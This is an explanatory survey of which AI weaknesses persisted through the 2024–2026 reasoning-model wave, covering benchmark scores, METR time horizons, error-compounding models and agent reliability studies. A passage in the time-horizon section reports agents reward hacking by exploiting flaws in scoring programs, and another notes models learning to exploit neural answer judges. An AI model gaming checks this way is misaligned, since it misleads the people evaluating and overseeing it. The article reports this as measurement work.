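# AI weaknesses that persisted through the 2024–2025 wave of reasoning models

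## What did reasoning models improve, and when does a weakness count as persistent?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic followed. By the end of 2025, the best scores in competition mathematics and on some abstract puzzles had risen from low to near the maximum.

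Five other abilities lagged. Models couldn't reliably finish long tasks as agents, acting over many steps through tools, a computer or a simulated world. Multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text, were weak at seeing and reasoning about space. They were also poor at predicting how physical objects behave. In unfamiliar interactive environments, models struggled to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Models were also poor at estimating how likely they were to be right.

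### How a reasoning model learns

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave few details of how the company had trained o1. A much fuller account came four months later, when DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a recipe that is surprisingly short. Take a question with a known answer, from mathematics, coding or logic. Have the model write 16 responses to it, each with its own reasoning. A program then checks each final answer, either by comparing it with the correct result or by running the model's code against prepared tests. Each response earns a reward r, and the training algorithm turns the rewards into an "advantage":

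A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive advantage (A) more probable and those with a negative one less probable, while limiting how far the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, with a reward of 1 for each right response and 0 for each wrong one (leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. If all 16 responses fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

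A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute by checking the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open language model, introduced the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and wrote the quantity to maximize as v(x, y) − β·KL. The term v is the checker's score for answer y to question x, KL measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. DeepSeek-AI avoided using a second neural network to judge answers on reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges.

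The gains were large but narrow. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned by this method alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its responses also grew longer, although the training did not reward length. It remained limited at writing and open-domain question answering, and DeepSeek-AI added other data and rewards to produce the final R1.

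Reasoning effort is the setting that controls how much computation a trained model uses on a question. A higher setting lets the same network produce a longer chain of reasoning, with more room to try alternatives and check them. ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved one puzzle with 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, while the heavier Gemini 3 Deep Think mode used 138,000 on it. Returns diminish steeply with more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) pointed out that o1's accuracy on AIME rose linearly only as computation grew exponentially. A score reported without its effort setting is therefore hard to interpret.

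### What improved

AIME was the first test to reach saturation, the point at which top scores are so high that a test no longer separates models. By December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) claimed a perfect score on that year's exam, while DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported 99% in *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

Models took longer to do well on FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI, especially on Tier 4, its hardest tier. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model had scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%. The two figures come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, cut the tier from 50 problems to 43. That update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath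 problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to errors in the test.

In an ARC-AGI task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. On the original set, ARC-AGI-1, scores took four years to rise from 0% (GPT-3) to 5% (GPT-4o). Then ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported 75.7% for a preview of OpenAI's o3, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the higher-scoring run cost $4,560 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the preview model on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and it later released a different model as o3. By July 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5, and in September OpenAI itself reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

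ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but adds symbols to interpret and rules that combine, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. Much of the progress on it in 2025 came from the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The startup Poetiq built a harness that generates, checks and revises solutions. ARC Prize verified that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) then reported 75% for Poetiq's system with GPT-5.2, though on the public puzzles. Cheaper solutions scored much lower, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) recorded 24% for the best entry in the year's open competition.

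| Test | Earlier score | December 2025 | Later score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME | 9.3% (GPT-4o) and 74.4% (o1), 2024 exam | 100% (GPT-5.2 Thinking), 2025 exam | Saturated |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 14.6% (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) and 18% (o1-preview) | 90.5% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), OpenAI's figure |
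| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% (GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025) | 54.2% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 75% (GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness, December 25, 2025), public puzzles |

### The jagged profile

Odd failures occurred alongside high scores of this kind. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describes a software engineer who needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked leading chatbots whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, a few months after systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

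A jagged capability profile is a pattern of abilities far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. In a 2023 study of knowledge workers, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues used the term "jagged frontier" to describe the mismatch between the tasks AI could do and the tasks people found easy. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and Metz quotes his complaint that "it's not always obvious which is which". Metz also reports that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared.

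*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind preprint by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to measure jaggedness. A model's z-score on each task is its score minus the human average, divided by the human standard deviation. The z-scores are capped at a value such as 3 in either direction so that one superhuman skill does not dominate the index. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks. A model that is equally good, or equally bad, at every task relative to people has a J of 0.

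The worked example uses two tasks. On AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 out of 15. The human average is 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so its z-score is 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z-score of −1.02. These two z-scores give a J of 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, J fell to 0.91, mostly because its ARC-AGI-1 score rose to 75%.

Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it should be read only as one. The AIME average comes from people good enough to sit the exam, so the model's mathematics looks less superhuman than it would against ordinary adults. A perfect AIME paper also gives a z-score of only 2.5, so once a model is close to that, J can fall while the real gap between its mathematics and its other abilities keeps growing.

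### Three ways to show that a weakness persisted

The clearest evidence of whether a weakness has persisted comes from giving the same test to successive models. If scores barely change while AIME scores rise from 9% to 100%, the tested ability has lagged. But scores can also stay flat because the questions are faulty, as FrontierMath shows, or rise because models are familiar with the test. When ARC Prize checked Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colour codes even though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize considered this strong evidence that the training data had included ARC puzzles, but could not determine how much that had helped. A new harness or a higher effort setting can also raise a score without any change to the underlying model.

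Comparing models with people shows how far a model still has to go. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts many tests on one scale by expressing each year's best model as a percentage of the human baseline. The result depends on which humans set that baseline. The Decoder described Poetiq's 75% on ARC-AGI-2 as well beyond human level, whereas ARC Prize had expected, before the test came out, that a smart person would score over 95% with no training. The same score can therefore mean that the weakness is gone or that a gap of 20 points remains, depending on the baseline. A gap to humans at a single date also cannot show persistence, since it may be closing fast.

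The third approach measures how much extra reasoning improves scores on different tests. It compares the same model at low and high effort, or a reasoning model with its predecessor, and sets the gain beside the gain in mathematics. If more reasoning adds 35 points on AIME but only 2 on a test of spatial vision, the abilities that improved are not the ones the vision test requires. This approach comes closest to explaining why some abilities lagged. Its results are easy to misread, though, because a model already near the maximum score has little room to improve, and because a ten-point gain means something different at 10% than at 85%.

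This measure can also fail badly as a forecast. In September 2024, abstract puzzles would have counted as a persistent weakness. Between GPT-4o and o1-preview, the AIME score rose by 35 points and the ARC-AGI-1 score by only 13. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1 to o1-preview's 18%, in about a tenth of the time. ARC Prize concluded that systems like o1 would still struggle with problems that require brand-new reasoning, but three months later o3 scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1.

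All three methods have trouble with tests written after the wave began. People who write tests for current models want room for scores to improve, so they have a reason to keep the tasks that those models fail. ARC Prize openly designs each version of its test to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" and revises the design as AI improves, most recently with the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that academic studies in their field also typically begin with simple tests that expose a glaring failure, before moving to larger evaluations.

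A low score on such a test is real evidence that models fail at something people find easy, but weak evidence that they failed to improve at it while they improved at mathematics, because the score covers a single point in time. It also gives almost no indication of how common such failures are among tasks in general. Running older models on the new test helps show whether the ability has changed, but not how common the failures are. Better evidence comes from tests that predate o1, or from newer ones that have since been run on several generations of models.

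## How long a task can an AI agent finish unaided?

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. At a 50% success rate, the longest horizon grew from about an hour in early 2025 to about twelve hours in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon in February 2026 was still only a little over an hour.

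The hours describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR first times people on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow person. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or times from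 its own quality checks.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses two numbers for each agent. The first, h, is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The second, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the other commonly quoted figure:

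80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

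The tasks are also a narrow sample of work. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and all are self-contained, with success criteria a program can check. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster.

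### The 50% and 80% horizons side by side

METR's figures for 2025 come from its original set of 170 tasks. The values for o3 and GPT-5 are from a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026). The 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). Its 80% figure is calculated from the same post, which reports that correcting for noise would raise it by 9%, to 1 h 16 min.

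| Model | Released | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

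From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also from November 2025, had a slightly longer 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. Both horizons then grew quickly. Some of the jump to Claude Opus 4.6 is due to the new task suite, which also raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 3 h 34 min and Claude Opus 4.5's to 5 h 20 min. METR considers the long-run trends at 50% and 80% very similar, so the small gain at 80% in 2025 may have been a temporary departure from the trend.

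METR's next record-holder, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, though that estimate may be somewhat high.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with tasks far longer than those in its original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The account is second-hand, and a week is presumably the task length at which the models succeed half the time.

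### How reliable are the longest horizons?

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that agents couldn't do. The 1.1 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

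A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it fell from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. METR believes that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the best models, while the same noise lowers 80% horizons. This uncertainty affects the estimated speed of progress less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and doubling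 times changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even if we measured perfectly how long tasks take people, an extra hour wouldn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbed for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

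Some agents also pass tasks by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent may exploit a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score. When it built the new suite, METR also removed or revised some tasks that were easy to cheat on. A missed cheat distorts the results most among the longest tasks, where there are few other results to outweigh it.

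In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's whole approach. He argues that the tasks rarely punish mistakes, involve no other agents and seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR concedes much of the point about realism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A standard set of artificial tasks can still show progress from one model to the next, but it is much weaker evidence of how long a job someone could hand to an agent at work.

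### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The agent will finish 0.99^100, or 37%, of its attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90%.

More generally, if each step succeeds with probability q, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall success rate s is:

n = ln(s) / ln(q)

At 99% accuracy per step, the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of finishing a 22-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chances on tasks of 693 and 223 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold thus lets the agent finish tasks about ten times longer, even though its accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. A model's performance on short questions can therefore stay almost unchanged while its time horizon grows several times over.

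The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that nobody repairs them, and that step 90 is no harder than step 1. Real agents can rerun a failed test or undo a bad edit, and some mistakes are harmless.

The number of steps at 80% is always 0.32 times the number at 50%, whatever the accuracy per step, because ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. Toby Ord turned this into a general model of agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). His model gives each agent a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent which hasn't yet failed is as likely to fail in the next minute of the task as in any earlier one. (The minutes are again human working time.) Success then falls in the way a radioactive substance decays:

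p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If the model is right, the half-life is enough to calculate how long a task the agent can complete at any level of reliability.

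### Does the half-life model fit?

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model poorly. Its half-life of 4 h 49 min implies an 80% horizon of about 1 h 33 min, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, which is 0.09 of the half-life instead of the predicted 0.32. The half-life model predicts 94% success on 27-minute tasks, where METR's fitted curve gives 80%. Calculating the half-life from the 80% horizon instead gives 84 minutes, which implies only 9% success on tasks of 4 h 49 min, where METR's curve gives 50%. The other AI models in the table also have ratios below 0.32.

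Claude Opus 4.5 thus failed more often on short tasks, or succeeded more often on long ones, than a single constant hazard would imply. One interpretation is that the hazard falls during a task, because an agent that gets through the start has probably understood the job and is less likely to fail later. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) recounts that Ord came round to this view in 2026, concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". By then, Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible survival curve to METR's data and found that the hazard fell for the leading models and fell even faster for humans.

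Zhao argues that horizon curves can't support this conclusion, because they mix different tasks. For example, an agent could have a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its hazard would be constant on every task, but its pooled results would give an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 86 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. The pooled hazard appears to fall because most early failures occur on the tasks with the 20-minute half-life, while almost all successes on longer tasks come from the other half.

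Zhao proves a general version of this. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, METR's exact logistic curve could have come from a mixture of constant hazards or from a mixture of hazards that rise during each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these possibilities, and Zhao found no model in METR's data whose hazard clearly fell. For five frontier models on the original suite, the results were evidence against a falling hazard, but only under assumptions that the data can't verify.

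Some of the mismatch also comes from the curve fitting. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. When METR instead corrected for noise in the human times and gave all models the same slope, the 50% horizon was 7 h 51 min and the 80% horizon was 1 h 30 min. The ratio between them was 0.19, about twice the original but well short of 0.32.

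In practice, this means no fixed multiplier can convert the 50% horizon into a length of task that an agent will dependably finish. Taking a third of it would have overstated Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon more than threefold. The mismatch also suggests that agents fail for more than one reason. If random errors at a steady rate were the only problem, the half-life model should have predicted better.

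### Do agents make more errors as they go on?

Unlike METR's data, an experiment can track errors step by step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to common words. At every turn, it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Any failure must come from execution, because the model already has the instructions and all the knowledge it needs.

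Many models were close to perfect on the first turn and then got steadily worse. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones started with perfect accuracy. Without reasoning, step accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas the compounding calculation assumes it stays constant.

One possible cause was the growing length of the text the model had to read. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation history at chosen rates and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn, so that the length stayed the same and only the number of past errors changed. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, an effect they call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that a language model first learns to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and a text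 full of mistakes tends to continue with more of them. Increasing the size of the model didn't remove the effect.

Reasoning models stayed accurate at a later turn no matter how many errors the earlier turns contained. They could also execute far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning executed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet executed 432, while large models without reasoning failed after a few.

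Reasoning models clearly did better on long tasks in this respect, which may explain part of the growth in the time horizons METR measures. But the experiment is deliberately simple. An agent adding up numbers never has to decide what to do next or notice that its plan was wrong, and nothing in its surroundings changes.

### Tests of sustained work

Several newer tests also require those things. Their results are hard to interpret, first because of how they are scored. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but that score includes partial credit. An agent that completed seven of the ten parts of every task would score 70% without finishing a single task. The figure therefore isn't a completion rate and can't be compared with METR's pass-or-fail results.

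The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. The projects had taken human professionals 29 hours on average, and an agent gets credit only for a whole job. Human reviewers compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That result predates all the models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to today's level. It is striking for late 2025, however, because METR's 50% horizons had by then reached two to five hours. The projects were several times longer than that, and many involved images, sound or three-dimensional models, so length was probably not the only obstacle.

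Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can stay on task while running a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent starts with $500, has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, restock and set prices, and is scored on the money in its account at the end. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Both leading models made a profit over the year, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn around $63,000.

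In KellyBench (General Reasoning, 2026), agents manage a betting fund through a past season of English Premier League football. They have to build their own forecasting models from historical data, look for odds that are too generous and adjust as the season unfolds. All the frontier models in the original evaluation lost money on average. This is a harsh standard, since most people who bet against bookmakers also lose money. The test adds a setting in which sticking to the initial plan is a mistake.

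METR has tested AI agents on a research task with no upper limit on performance. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and over two years they cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. By METR's very uncertain estimate, a 1% gain takes a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that don't work. The newer models therefore produced gains comparable to a few days of skilled labour, but even the best was cheaper than human researchers only up to a budget of about $3,300.

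Models do even worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November 2026 update, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models of the same generation can reportedly finish a week-long task when a program can check the answer.

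### How often research agents need help

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work rather than from tasks designed as tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents, under human direction, could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's account of the announcement, over half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

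Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates for agents working alone:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates doubled or nearly tripled in seven months but still varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that required code to run finished models.

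OpenAI's agents thus still succeeded on just below 50% of tasks of two to four hours when the best models reportedly had a time horizon of a working week in METR's tests. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. From the companies' data, he derives a horizon of about 9 minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

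Part of that gap arises because the two figures time different people. A researcher who knows the codebase may need a tenth of the time that METR's outsiders would take, so 16 minutes at OpenAI could correspond to more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. That would still leave a three- or fourfold gap. Naam's benchmark figure is also extrapolated from a general index of capabilities rather than measured, and the human times inside the companies are estimates. The exact ratio is therefore very uncertain, but a large gap remains under any of these adjustments.

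On well-defined software tasks with checkable results, agents can now reliably complete much longer tasks than they could in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, while three months later Claude Opus 4.6 could do so on tasks of over an hour. None of these results shows an agent completing a full day's work at that success rate, and on the companies' own research tasks the comparable length is still only minutes.

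## Do AI systems succeed every time at tasks they can do?

An AI system that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt, even with identical instructions. Researchers at Princeton University found this to be common among AI agents released up to mid-2026, including the most capable ones. The best models are much more consistent on very easy questions. In a Google DeepMind test from November 2026, the top model answered every question correctly on every attempt in 92.4% of question groups.

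### Counting repeated attempts

Researchers use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts, but only a 66% chance of solving it all four times.

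Pass@k is more useful when someone can easily recognise a correct result. A programmer with good tests can run a model four times and keep the version that works. Pass^k matters more to an airline, because its customer-service agent gets one attempt per customer and has no chance to redo a wrong refund before it goes out.

A model's average success rate isn't enough to calculate either measure for a whole test. Suppose two models both average 90%. The first solves each task 90% of the time, so its pass^4 is 66% and its pass@4 is 99.99%. The second always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, so both measures are 90% no matter how many attempts it gets.

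### How consistent are agents from run to run?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA, a test for general assistants, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

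Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks the next word, to zero where the model allowed it, but the runs still differed. One possible cause is that rounding in a computer's arithmetic can depend on how busy the server is. This can change a word early in a task, which can then change the steps the agent takes.

To measure how far the five runs agreed, Rabanser and colleagues calculated an outcome consistency score:

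C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeeded. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, and the score equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance to that maximum. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. One failure in five runs (p = 0.8) lowers the score from 1 to 0.36.

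The following invented agents all succeed in 80% of their attempts:

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves 80 tasks in 100, never solves the other 20 | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Always solves 60 tasks in 100, solves the other 40 half the time | 99% | 61% | 0.60 |
| Solves every task 80% of the time | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |

All the real agents had low outcome consistency, and the newest frontier models did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Faulty tasks don't seem to be the reason for the low consistency. Every model was more accurate on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full 50, but many agents were no more consistent.

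Using only five runs makes the agents look slightly better than they are. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time would get an average score of about 0.49, because five runs often agree by chance. Setting the temperature to zero probably also makes them look better, since people who want the highest accuracy may need more randomness.

Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. An agent might search, read and calculate in every run, but in a different sequence each time. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA, so the cost of a job is hard to predict.

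Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The scoring formula could also explain the result, because it gives full marks for failing a task five times out of five. A weak model can therefore score well by failing most tasks every time. The score is independent of accuracy only in the sense that a model can reach 1.00 at any accuracy, and comparisons are easiest to interpret between models with similar accuracy.

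Reasoning models were generally more reliable than models without reasoning, though the gain in reliability was smaller than the gain in accuracy. The comparison may slightly understate their reliability. Reasoning models had no adjustable temperature and ran at their default settings, so some of their variation may come from randomness that the researchers had switched off in the other models.

### Rephrased instructions and broken tools

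Users don't repeat a request word for word, and the software an agent depends on sometimes breaks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore changed the test conditions in three ways. They scored each agent by dividing its new accuracy by its original accuracy, capping the score at 1.

They first had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of every instruction. They then made tools fail at random 20% of the time, for example by returning an error instead of a result. Finally, they changed the data format and the names in the tools' interfaces, as a routine software update might.

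Most models scored close to the maximum with the failing tools and the changed formats. Paraphrases caused more trouble, and models differed a lot in how much accuracy they lost. The latest models showed modest improvement. When a tool breaks, an error message tells the agent that something has gone wrong, and it can simply try again. But nothing alerts an agent that it has misread a request, such as when a customer asks to "end" a plan instead of "cancel" it. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so some of the loss may also come from slight changes in meaning, which would count against the agent.

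Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. They think τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail.

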